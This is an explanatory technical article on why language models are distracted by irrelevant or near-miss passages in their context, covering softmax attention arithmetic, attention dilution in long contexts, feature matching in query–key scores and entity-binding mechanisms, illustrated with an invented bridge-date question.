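# Why language models attend to irrelevant context: attention, internal circuits and architectures that suppress noise

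## What is distraction, and where does attention come into it?

A large language model answers a question by predicting, one piece at a time, the text that should follow its prompt. The prompt often contains more than the question. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, software searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds before the question. Some of these passages will not help the model answer. Distraction occurs when such text makes the model's answer worse, and the unhelpful text is called a distractor.

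Suppose a prompt contains three passages followed by the question "In what year did Harlow Bridge open?" Passage A contains the sentence "Harlow Bridge opened in 1931." Passage B contains "Harlow Tunnel opened in 1954." Passage C contains "Potters glaze stoneware before the second firing." The bridge and the tunnel are made up, so a model can't have learned the date in training and has to get it from passage A. The gold answer, the one scored as correct, is 1931.

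If the model answers 1954, passage B has distracted it. Passage B is a near-miss passage, which shares a topic, several words and a type of answer (a year) with the question but doesn't answer it. Some of the measurements below indicate that text like passage C can also harm a model's answers, although it seems harmless by comparison because it mentions neither Harlow nor any year.

Calling the mistake careless reading, as we might if a person made it, explains very little about a model because it doesn't identify which step of the computation went wrong. Finding that step requires a little technical background.

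### From tokens to an answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. (Many models split a year into two tokens. The Harlow example ignores this and treats "1931" and "1954" as one token each.) The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that is already there. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) writes the update for one position at layer ℓ as

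x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The running total x is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. A wrong year that reaches the end of the prompt at an early layer can therefore influence everything computed there afterwards.

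An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and these heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. So if "1954" gets from passage B into the answer, a head or a chain of heads carried it there, perhaps by way of the question's words. This is the basic reason for looking at attention when a model misuses its context.

The arithmetic inside a head goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. From the residual stream at each position the head computes three shorter vectors, using matrices that it acquired in training. The query q belongs to the position that is doing the reading. The key k belongs to a position that the head might read from, and the head compares it with the query. The value v holds what that position will pass on. For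 a head reading from the last position of the prompt, where the answer has to appear, the steps are:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

head write = (Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ) W_O

Here j runs over all positions up to and including the current one, and d is the number of components in a query or key. The number sⱼ is the query–key score of position j. The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one. The third line takes the weighted average of the values and uses the output matrix W_O to convert it to a vector the size of the residual stream. The head adds this vector, called the head write, to the residual stream.

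As an example with invented numbers, suppose a head has d = 64, as in the original transformer, and only three tokens matter: "1931", "1954" and "glaze". If the dot products of the query with their keys are 32, 24 and 0, dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores of 4, 3 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The head's output is therefore a blend, mostly from "1931" but partly from "1954". The total weight of 0.28 on the two unhelpful tokens is attention noise.

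The division by √d can greatly increase the attention a near-miss passage gets. In the example, the weight on "1954" is 0.27, but without the division it would be about 0.0003. Vaswani and colleagues included the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large: if the components of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Large scores push softmax into a region where it hardly responds to small changes, which they suspected was making training harder. Training can sharpen a head again by making its queries and keys longer. How much of a head's attention a near-miss passage gets depends on the gap between two scores, and a modest gap still leaves it with a substantial share.

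The requirement that the weights sum to one also leads to attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink as a token, usually the first in the prompt, that takes a disproportionate share of attention while carrying little information. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which coined the name, attributes sinks to softmax, which must still distribute all the weight when a query has no strong match in the context.

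After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a logit, its raw score as the next token, and a final softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Since the residual stream is a sum and the multiplication is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every head, one for every MLP and one for the initial token vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out this decomposition in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

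It lets a researcher measure how much one head adds directly to the logits of "1931" and "1954". A head that adds 1.5 to the first and 2 to the second raises the logit of the gold answer but still favours the wrong one by 0.5. Because transformers rescale the residual stream before reading from it, the split is exact only if that scale stays fixed. The direct term also leaves out any effect the head has through later layers.

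### Where a head reads and what it writes

The equations contain two separate operations. Queries and keys set the attention weights, which determine where the head reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes from that position. Elhage and colleagues called these the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and their central observation about heads was that the choice of source is completely separable from the content that moves. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still explains attention in these terms.

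They justify treating the halves independently with a thought experiment, in which a model is run once to record every attention weight, then run again with those weights frozen. In a model built only from attention heads, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. The attention weights account for all the selection, and the rest of the computation moves information in a fixed way.

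In the Harlow question, once a given amount of weight has landed on "1954", the value–output half of a head writes the same vector whether the prompt asked about the bridge or the tunnel. Any sensitivity to the difference has to come from the query–key half, or from a later component that discounts what the head wrote. By the middle layers, however, the residual stream at "1954" may also contain information from earlier heads that this date belongs to a tunnel. The head may then copy that information along with the date, but a later layer would still have to use it.

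Elhage and colleagues found a small-scale version of the problem in the simplest transformers they studied. A single head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because the query–key half matches both "in" and "at" with "keep", while the value–output half links "keep" with both endings, and neither half can restrict each ending to the correct preposition. In the one-layer model whose heads they counted, 10 of 12 also did a significant amount of copying, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's logit. These models had no MLPs, so the count should not be generalized to modern systems. The separation of the two halves can be generalized, because it follows from the algebra of the head, not the model's size.

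### Five kinds of context

"Irrelevant" is an imprecise word for context that distracts a model. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question about which continent Greece is on. "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia" and "Greece is in Asia" would not push a model in the same direction, but a definition based only on whether the correct answer is present treats them alike, because none of them contains it.

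*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five classes of context. Golden context contains the correct answer. Counterfactual context asserts a competing answer to the same question. Related context states the same relation about a different entity. Irrelevant context is a coherent sentence from an unrelated domain, with no entity, relation or topic in common with the question. Random context is an arbitrary token or short string. The paper illustrates the classes with the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and reports how much each kind of prefix changed the logit of "Berlin" relative to the prompt alone.

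| Class | Harlow example | Example in Kukreja and colleagues | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | Harlow Bridge opened in 1931. | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual | Harlow Bridge opened in 1948. | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Related | Harlow Tunnel opened in 1954. | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant | Potters glaze stoneware before the second firing. | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
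| Random | Lantern. | Calculator. | −0.2 |

A fall of 2.3 in a token's logit cuts its odds to about a tenth against any token whose logit has not changed. The sentence about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin" nearly as much as the false claim about Munich did, although a shorter version, "Computers are useful", lowered it by only 1.1. These figures are for one question, and the paper's experiments used open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the ordering is suggestive at best.

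The Harlow near-miss, passage B, belongs to the related class, and the table shows that related context, surprisingly, helped. Kukreja and colleagues describe such a sentence as a one-shot demonstration of the task. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" shows that a city should come next. Niu and colleagues report a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Its leading continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but adding a prefix about Russia and Russian made "Spanish" the top continuation.

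The same kind of text can help in one prompt and mislead in another, probably in part because these models had already learned about Berlin and Spanish in training and needed only a hint about the form of the reply, whereas the information about Harlow Bridge is only in passage A. A rise in the gold answer's logit also doesn't guarantee that the model will give that answer. Passage B may raise the logit of "1931" by making it obvious that the answer should be a year, but raise the logit of "1954" by more. Related text is a distractor only when it fails to help, which can be determined only by comparing both logits.

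The five classes also leave some cases out. "Engineers repainted Harlow Bridge in 1954" shares the question's entity but changes the relation, so it is neither related nor irrelevant as defined above, yet it is a near-miss passage. Papers also differ in what they call a counterfactual prefix. Niu and colleagues use the term for a false statement about some other entity, such as a wrong date for the tunnel, which is a near-miss passage. Kukreja and colleagues use it for a false answer to the question itself. That is contradictory evidence, and repeating it is arguably a reasonable response to the prompt.

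### What the early experiments left open

The modern study of the problem starts with *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023). To build a test called GSM-IC, they took 100 school arithmetic problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and generated 58,052 variants, each with one added sentence that left the solution unchanged. Codex, an OpenAI model of the period, solved 95.0% of the original problems with step-by-step reasoning, but only 72.4% of a sample of the variants. Its accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the topic of the problem and 80.7% when it was off topic. Codex is long out of date, but Kukreja and colleagues still used GSM-IC as one of their tests in 2026. Shi and colleagues measured only the model's behaviour and did not look inside it to find out why the added sentences changed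 its answers.

Several internal failures could produce the answer 1954, and it helps to separate where the model attends, what it copies and how later layers use the result. The heads that feed the last position may have given passage B more weight than passage A. A head can also attend to the right sentence but copy "Harlow", or something about bridges, instead of the year. Or both dates may have reached the last position, with 1931 strongly represented, and the later layers may still have favored 1954.

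The pottery passage shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. It contains no year to copy, so if it lowers the logit of "1931", it must do so in some way other than by supplying a rival date. Attention weights show only that a head attended to a passage, not whether this changed the answer. To establish that, researchers have to intervene on the computation itself.

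## Why does softmax attention always give irrelevant text some weight?

Softmax computes each attention weight by dividing an exponential by a sum of exponentials, and exponentials are always positive. Even a token with a query–key score of −20 gets a tiny weight. The exceptions are tokens that the model's design hides from the attention head, such as those later in the text, and tokens whose weight is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Because the weights sum to one, any weight on irrelevant tokens leaves less for the relevant ones.

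Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by e¹⁰ and leaves the weights unchanged. So a head can't ignore a whole prompt by giving everything in it a low score. If all the scores are equally low, softmax spreads the attention evenly.

### Diffuse noise and a strong competitor

Suppose that in the Harlow question a head reading from the last position gives "1931" a score of 5, "1954" a score of 4, and each of n background tokens a score of 0. Since e⁵ ≈ 148, e⁴ ≈ 55 and e⁰ = 1, the weight on the correct year is

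148 / (148 + 55 + n)

| Background tokens (n) | Weight on "1931" | Weight on "1954" | Weight on all background | Ratio of "1931" to "1954" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 2.7 |

Attention noise, the total weight on everything except "1931", rises from 0.51 to 0.985 as the background grows. The ratio between the two years stays at e, about 2.7, because both weights have the same denominator. Length dilutes the right answer and the near miss equally. (This assumes that the extra text leaves the two scores alone. In the deeper layers of a real model it may change them, because the queries and keys there already contain information from the rest of the prompt.)

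The noise therefore has two parts, which cause different problems. One is diffuse noise, which is weight spread thinly over many tokens, and the other is strong competitors, one or a few tokens with scores close to the answer's.

Suppose each unit of weight on a year adds 10 to that year's logit. With 100 background tokens, the head adds 4.9 to "1931" and 1.8 to "1954", a lead of 3.1 for the right year. With 10,000, it adds 0.15 and 0.05, a lead of only 0.09, which almost anything else in the model could override. Diffuse noise shrinks the lead but can't reverse it, whereas a competitor can. If "1954" had the higher score, the head would add more to the wrong year's logit in a prompt of any length.

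The two problems are partly linked. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) separates growth of the softmax denominator from growth of the highest competing score, and notes that a longer context increases both. With more tokens, one is more likely to score highly by accident. If background scores were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of 100 would average about 2.5 and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9, almost as high as the near miss in the example.

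### How far ahead the answer has to be

Without a near miss, the answer gets half the weight when its exponential equals the background total. If the answer scores s and the n background tokens score 0, this means eˢ = n, or

s = ln n

The required lead is 4.6 for 100 tokens, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. The required lead grows slowly, but a head that learned to produce a lead of 5 on short texts won't automatically produce one of 14 on long texts.

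A near miss that scores d below the answer raises the requirement to ln n − ln(1 − e⁻ᵈ), which adds only 0.46 when d = 1. But with m near misses at distance d, the answer's weight can't exceed 1/(1 + m e⁻ᵈ), a bound given in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025). Three near misses one point behind keep the answer's weight below 0.48 even if there is no background at all. Lowering the background scores therefore doesn't help, and the only remedy is a larger gap between the answer and the near misses.

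Real background tokens don't all have the same score. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, treat the background scores as independent draws from one distribution and find that keeping a share p of the weight on the answer requires a score of about

ln N + ln M + ln(p / (1 − p))

where N is the number of tokens and M is the average of the exponentiated background scores. The last term vanishes for p = ½. The middle one shows that variation among the irrelevant tokens is costly. If their scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2 and follow a normal distribution, ln M is 2, because the few high scorers dominate the sum. The logarithmic growth itself is peculiar to softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that a replacement function able to give exact zeros needs only a fixed gap.

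### What the dispersion theorem proves

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that a standard transformer can't compensate indefinitely for longer inputs by producing ever larger scores.

Veličković and colleagues prove that if all n scores lie within a range of width δ, no token's weight can be more than e^δ / n. In the Harlow example δ is 5, so with 10,000 background tokens the limit is 0.0148, just above the actual weight of 0.0145. If δ stays fixed, every weight, including the largest, must shrink towards zero as n grows. They call this dispersion.

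Their theorem shows that δ has a limit in any model with a finite vocabulary, continuous layers, heads that attend to the whole context and a softmax temperature above zero. (The temperature divides every score before softmax, so a lower temperature sharpens attention.) A finite vocabulary confines the initial token vectors to a bounded region. Continuous feedforward layers map any bounded region to another, and attention produces weighted averages, which can't fall outside the range of the vectors they average. Queries and keys therefore stay bounded at every layer, however long the input is, and so do their dot products.

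The input length at which this bound starts to matter grows exponentially with δ. When Veličković and colleagues ran about 4,000 tokens of code through Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, δ averaged 5.7 across heads and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. A head with the average δ could have given no token in that file more than about 7% of its attention. For a head at the top of the range, the bound doesn't limit attention until the input exceeds 2.6 million tokens. The theorem therefore explains why a typical head has to spread its attention in a long document, but it barely constrains the sharpest heads, which are the most likely to find an answer.

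The same paper describes a much smaller network with one attention head, trained to report the class of the highest-valued item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell as the sets grew, from 98.6% at 16 items to 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Dilution is probably only part of the reason, because the larger sets also contained closer competitors. The item values were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the expected gap between the two highest is about 0.06 with 16 items but only 0.00006 with 16,384.

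### Making the scores grow with length

If the required lead grows as ln n, an obvious response is to multiply the scores by ln n. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, let a small model learn a separate multiplier for every context size and found that the learned values followed a logarithmic curve. The resulting function, Scalable-Softmax, replaces each exponential e^z with

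n^(s·z) = e^((s ln n)·z)

where s is a number that each head learns. In the Harlow example the background total is still n, but the answer's exponential is now n^(5s), so the answer keeps its share if 5s is greater than 1. In general its lead over the background has to exceed 1/s, and this threshold doesn't depend on length.

Nakanishi uses s = 0.43 in an illustration. At that value, the weight on "1931" rises from 0.87 with 100 background tokens to 0.98 with 10,000. A smaller s is less effective. Nakanishi also swapped the new function into a model that had finished ordinary training, starting with s = 0.168. At that value the threshold is about 6, which is more than the answer's lead of 5, so the weight on "1931" would still fall as background tokens are added, from 0.28 to 0.18.

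The scaling also changes the near-miss ratio, which ordinary softmax leaves constant. If the two candidates' scores differ by d, the ratio becomes n^(s·d). With s = 0.43 and d = 1, it is 7 for 100 tokens and 52 for 10,000. Scaling amplifies the head's ranking of the candidates even when that ranking is wrong. If the two scores are swapped, the wrong year gets 98% of the weight in the longer prompt. If the scores are equal, the weights stay equal at every length.

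Nakanishi tested Scalable-Softmax on models with 162 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained on sequences of only 1,024 tokens. The models had to recall a seven-digit number from a sentence such as "The special magic Tokyo number is: 8106422." The model that used Scalable-Softmax from the start reliably retrieved the number in contexts about ten times the training length, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. Switching to Scalable-Softmax later gave only part of this improvement.

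Two features of the test limit what it shows about distraction. Before testing, Nakanishi changed a position-encoding setting by a factor of 50, which harmed the standard model even on short texts, so dilution may not account for the whole difference. The task also inserted only one magic-number sentence into each context, so it tested how the models handle diffuse noise, not whether they confuse one city's number with another's.

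Sharpening an existing model's attention without further training can reduce its accuracy. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) lowered the softmax temperature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1 to 0.9, and accuracy fell at every proportion of near-miss passages they tried. They attribute this to the model having been trained at a temperature of 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), a study of retrieval at the million-token scale, considers both ln N scaling and the cruder option of shortlisting documents so that most of the background never enters the softmax.

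### Measurements in long contexts

Gao and colleagues also measured the gaps that the theory depends on. They built prompts of up to 128,000 tokens by mixing a gold passage, which contained the answer, with repeated filler ("The grass is green. The sky is blue…") and near-miss passages from Wikipedia, which they screened to exclude any that contained the answer. In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that attended most to the gold passage, the gold passage's score averaged 7 to 10 points above the filler's but only 2 to 3 points above that of the near misses.

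These gaps have very different effects on how much attention the gold passage keeps. The estimates here use the middle of each range and assume that the gold passage has 125 tokens and that all tokens in a passage have the same score. In 128,000 tokens of filler, the gold passage would keep about 83% of the attention. Replacing a tenth of the filler with near-miss text would cut that to 10%, and replacing the rest would cut it to about 1%. Accuracy followed a similar curve when Gao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. The first tenth of near-miss text brought 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

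One of their results fits the softmax account badly. They shortened contaminated prompts from 131,000 tokens to 47,000 by removing either near-miss passages or random Wikipedia passages, and accuracy recovered about equally. The effects of the two treatments differed only when almost no near-miss text was left. If near misses dominated the denominator as they do against repeated filler, removing the random passages should have helped very little. Perhaps random encyclopedia text competes far better than sentences about grass, or perhaps length also hurts accuracy in a way that doesn't involve the denominator.

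*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between unrelated filler and text that resembles the answer, based on five open models of at most 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a statement like "The secret code of the river is 4821" and then asked for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept an accuracy of at least 0.96 when 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence surrounded the statement. When the filler was other statements in the same format, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

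That collapse is weaker evidence about near misses than it looks, because some of the added statements contradicted the correct answer. They gave a different code for the river itself, and nothing in the prompt marked one code as the true one, so the model had no sound way to choose. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens that happened to contain no contradictions, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 even though the text was full of codes for other things. Those codes were near misses, and they did almost no harm, possibly because the question repeated the wording of the evidence exactly. Every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more included at least one contradiction, so this setup didn't measure the effect of near misses alone at those lengths.

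Liu's experiment also bears on the claim that length alone lowers accuracy. Du and colleagues had earlier hidden the filler from attention without changing the position numbers of the remaining text, and accuracy still fell. Hidden tokens receive no weight, so attention noise couldn't have been the direct cause. Liu repeated the procedure on the retrieval task with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all. Liu's explanation is that hiding the text leaves a long jump in position numbers, of a kind that didn't occur in the model's training.

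Figures for "attention dilution" from different papers aren't always comparable. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that a conventionally fine-tuned model directs only 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context, compared with 41.4% under the paper's own training method. But the paper counts attention to sinks and favoured positions as dilution too, so the other 86.5% doesn't all go to irrelevant passages.

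### Does this make distraction inevitable?

Mohsin and colleagues call distraction by irrelevant context a "fundamental vulnerability" of self-attention, and describe the gap between a model's nominal and usable context as a "mathematical necessity". However, softmax's positive weights don't establish that distraction is guaranteed.

A positive weight on an irrelevant token produces a wrong answer only if several other things happen. The token's value vector has to change the head's output, and the contributions of different tokens may cancel. Other heads and later layers have to leave the effect in place, and the resulting change in the logits has to be larger than the gold answer's lead. In the example with 10,000 background tokens, 98.5% of the attention is noise, but the head still favours 1931.

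In Liu's measurements of the eight heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B that attended most to the evidence, the weight on the evidence could fall to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short prompt, with almost no loss. Below that level the loss rose steeply. Some of the other 0.65 would have been on attention sinks. Liu also didn't intervene on the weights, so the result is a correlation, and the model is small. Still, it suggests that some weight on irrelevant text does little or no damage.

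Veličković and colleagues do establish a narrower claim, that a single head cannot always identify the highest-ranked token once the input is long enough. They consider an input where one token is *a* and all the others are a lower-ranked *b*. Once the weight on *a* falls below the precision of the computer's arithmetic, the head's output is the same as for an input containing only *b*, so the model must get one of the two inputs wrong. For a head with Gemma 2B's average δ, their formula puts this point at about 38,000 tokens in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, and at about 2.5 billion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The length at which failure is certain may therefore be far beyond anything a model will process.

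They sketch how the argument extends to deep transformers. The residual stream preserves the information about *a* at its own position, but if attention has dispersed in every head that could read it, no later layer can move it to the position where the answer has to appear. Later layers can make up for one noisy head only if another head has copied the answer. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* reaches a similar conclusion about models that write out their reasoning before answering. The extra text can't recover an answer whose attention weight is diluted unless the model gives the relevant passage substantial weight at some point while writing it.

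## Why do near-miss passages score almost as high as the right one?

The earlier examples gave "1931" a query–key score of 5 and "1954" a score of 4. Those numbers were invented, but Gao and colleagues also found that near misses scored only 2 to 3 points below the passage with the answer. The gap is small because a head's score adds up many separate matches between the question and the text, and a near miss lacks only one or two of them.

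### The score as a sum of matches

Let xᵢ be the residual stream at the reading position and xⱼ the one at a position the head might read. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce the query and the key, the score is

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ / √d, where M = W_Qᵀ W_K

This is a bilinear form, meaning that the score is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays fixed. Suppose each vector is a sum of features, which are directions that stand for properties such as "concerns Harlow" or "is a year". If feature a has strength uₐ at the reading position and feature b has strength w_b at the position being read, the score becomes

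sᵢⱼ = Σₐ Σ_b uₐ w_b (fₐᵀ M f_b) / √d

There is one term for every pair of features. The head learns the part in brackets during training, and it doesn't depend on the prompt. It sets how much the presence of a in the question raises the score of a token with b. The two features can differ, so a head can match "the answer should be a year" with "this token is a year".

In the Harlow question, suppose that a matching place name adds 2 to the score, a matching relation ("opened") adds 2 and a matching type of structure adds 1. The table gives the resulting score for the year in each sentence. The pottery sentence has no year, so its entry is the score of any word in it.

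| Sentence | Place | Relation | Structure | Score | Weight relative to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow Bridge opened in 1931. | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Harlow Tunnel opened in 1954. | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.37 |
| Engineers repainted Harlow Bridge in 1954. | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Corby Bridge opened in 1962. | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Potters glaze stoneware before the second firing. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |

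Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns the sum into a product. Each missing match therefore divides the weight by a fixed factor, e² ≈ 7.4 for the place name but only e ≈ 2.7 for the type of structure. If the structure were worth 5, its absence would divide the weight by 148, and the tunnel would get very little attention. But the feature that distinguishes the right passage from a near miss changes with the question and the passages. The sentence about repainting differs from the right passage in the relation, while Corby Bridge differs in the place. A head would need a large value for every feature to give all the near misses very little weight, and Veličković and colleagues' theorem limits how large scores can get.

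Some heads may not encode the type of structure. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, but each head's queries and keys have only 128, so the head's matrix M discards at least 3,968 dimensions. If the difference between a bridge and a tunnel lies in the discarded part, both years score 4 and get equal weight. Sharpening cannot separate equal scores, so only another head or a later layer can distinguish the two years.

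The three features are a simplification. The algebra holds for any way of splitting the vectors into parts, but the parts may not mean anything to a person, and a real score may come from hundreds of small terms. The score also depends on position. Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on where their tokens are, so the same match can add more to the score at one distance than at another.

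### How much do shared words contribute?

The easiest match for an attention head to make is on a word that occurs in both the question and the passage. Models can exploit this in standard long-context tests, which hide a relevant sentence (the "needle") in a long irrelevant text (the "haystack") and then ask about it in nearly the same words.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses needles that share almost no words with their questions. For example, the needle may place a character next to the Semper Opera House while the question asks who has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short contexts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models fell below half of their short-context scores. The newer GPT-4.1 also lost accuracy as contexts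 grew, but less than GPT-4o did.

These questions are also harder because the model has to make an inference as well as find a sentence. Modarressi and colleagues therefore put wording from the needle back into the question, and most of the loss in long contexts disappeared. That makes the missing overlap a better explanation than the inference alone. When they instead added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword, accuracy fell further. In the feature account, a shared word raises the score of any passage that contains it, whether or not the passage answers the question.

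Later results on small open models show the same decline. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score on the benchmark fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 4.0%. On QA-1, a question-answering task, the two models lost only about 10 points over that range. The paper's method, which adjusts the rotary encoding to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's benchmark score to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000. So part of the difficulty comes from how position affects the attention score, not just from which words match. All of these models are small or old by current standards, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to the best systems of 2026.

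A result in *UNREAL* (2026) is closer to the Harlow problem, because the right passage was always in the prompt and only the distractors varied. Distractors chosen by a retrieval step lowered the score on the same benchmark more than an equal number of random ones, and the gap widened as more distractors were added. The retrieved passages presumably resembled the question more, but the comparison doesn't show which kind of resemblance lowered the score.

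The same paper also uses a model's own queries and keys to search the context. It averages the keys over each chunk of text and the queries over the question, takes the dot product of the two averages in every head, and averages the results across the heads of a layer. Because the dot product is bilinear, each head's result equals the average score over all pairs of a question token and a chunk token. A chunk on the same general subject as the question could therefore outrank one whose relevance depends on a single word.

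These experiments show that overlap affects accuracy in the direction the feature account predicts. None of them measured the scores of individual features, so they do not show that a head adds 2 for a place name.

### How the model keeps facts apart

In the table, the score for "1931" includes a match on "bridge", but the word "bridge" is at a different position. The match can count at "1931" only if an earlier head has moved information about the bridge there, and it must have moved the right information. "Harlow Tunnel, which replaced an old bridge, opened in 1954" also contains Harlow, "opened" and a bridge. If the earlier heads gathered every property in the sentence at its year, "1954" would score 5 as well.

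Researchers call the task of keeping such facts together binding. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model tags the tokens of an entity and its attribute with a shared "binding ID", which then serves as one more feature to match. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) summarise the wider research as finding that the last token of a group collects information about the other members, so a head can later use one member to find another. They add that earlier studies, including Feng and Steinhardt's, either used lists of only two or three groups or explained the models' behaviour poorly on longer ones.

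Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could answer "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie."

- The positional mechanism works out that pie is in the second group and retrieves the person from the second group.
- The lexical mechanism uses "pie" itself to find the name bound to it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "Ann" that the model formed at an earlier step.

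The model needs a pointer because tokens can receive information only from earlier text. The token "Ann" can't contain anything about the pie, which is mentioned after her name. An earlier step has to establish which name to look for, and the head then matches that name directly.

To tell the mechanisms apart, they used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. The original prompt paired Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asked what Tim loves. The second prompt paired Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the residual stream at the last position, just before retrieval starts, from the second run into the first. If the vector contains "second group", the answer to the original prompt should become jam. If it contains "Ann", the answer should be ale, and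 if it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be pie. If the patch has no effect, the answer should stay tea.

The vector contained all three signals. Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, was tested on lists of 20 groups. Position almost entirely determined its answers for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

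They then modelled the logit of the candidate in group i as

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}

Here N is a bell curve centred on the group that the positional signal indicates, and its width, σ, is larger for groups in the middle. The other two terms each add a fixed amount to the single group that the lexical or reflexive signal indicates. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 on average against the model's real output, where 1 means identical probabilities. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, but much of that difference comes from assuming that position is exact. A bell curve with no lexical or reflexive term scored 0.69 to 0.84, depending on where the answer stood in its group.

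Every entity in these prompts was unique, so applying the result to two passages that share a name is an inference. If the model uses position to answer the Harlow question, its errors should come from neighbouring passages, and moving passage B away from passage A should make 1954 less likely. A nearby passage about another town's tunnel would be almost as likely to cause an error as one that shares the name, because the name plays no part once the model has selected a position.

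The lexical mechanism predicts the reverse. "Harlow" leads to both years, so renaming the tunnel should help a great deal and distance should matter little. With the reflexive mechanism, the shared name can cause an error only while the model is forming the pointer. If the pointer indicates 1954, the error has already happened, and if it indicates 1931, passage B should have no further effect on that signal.

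The lexical prediction probably matters most here, because the year comes at the end of its sentence. When the answer was the last of three entities in its group, removing the lexical term lowered the formula's score from 0.94 to 0.75, while removing the reflexive term lowered it only to 0.92.

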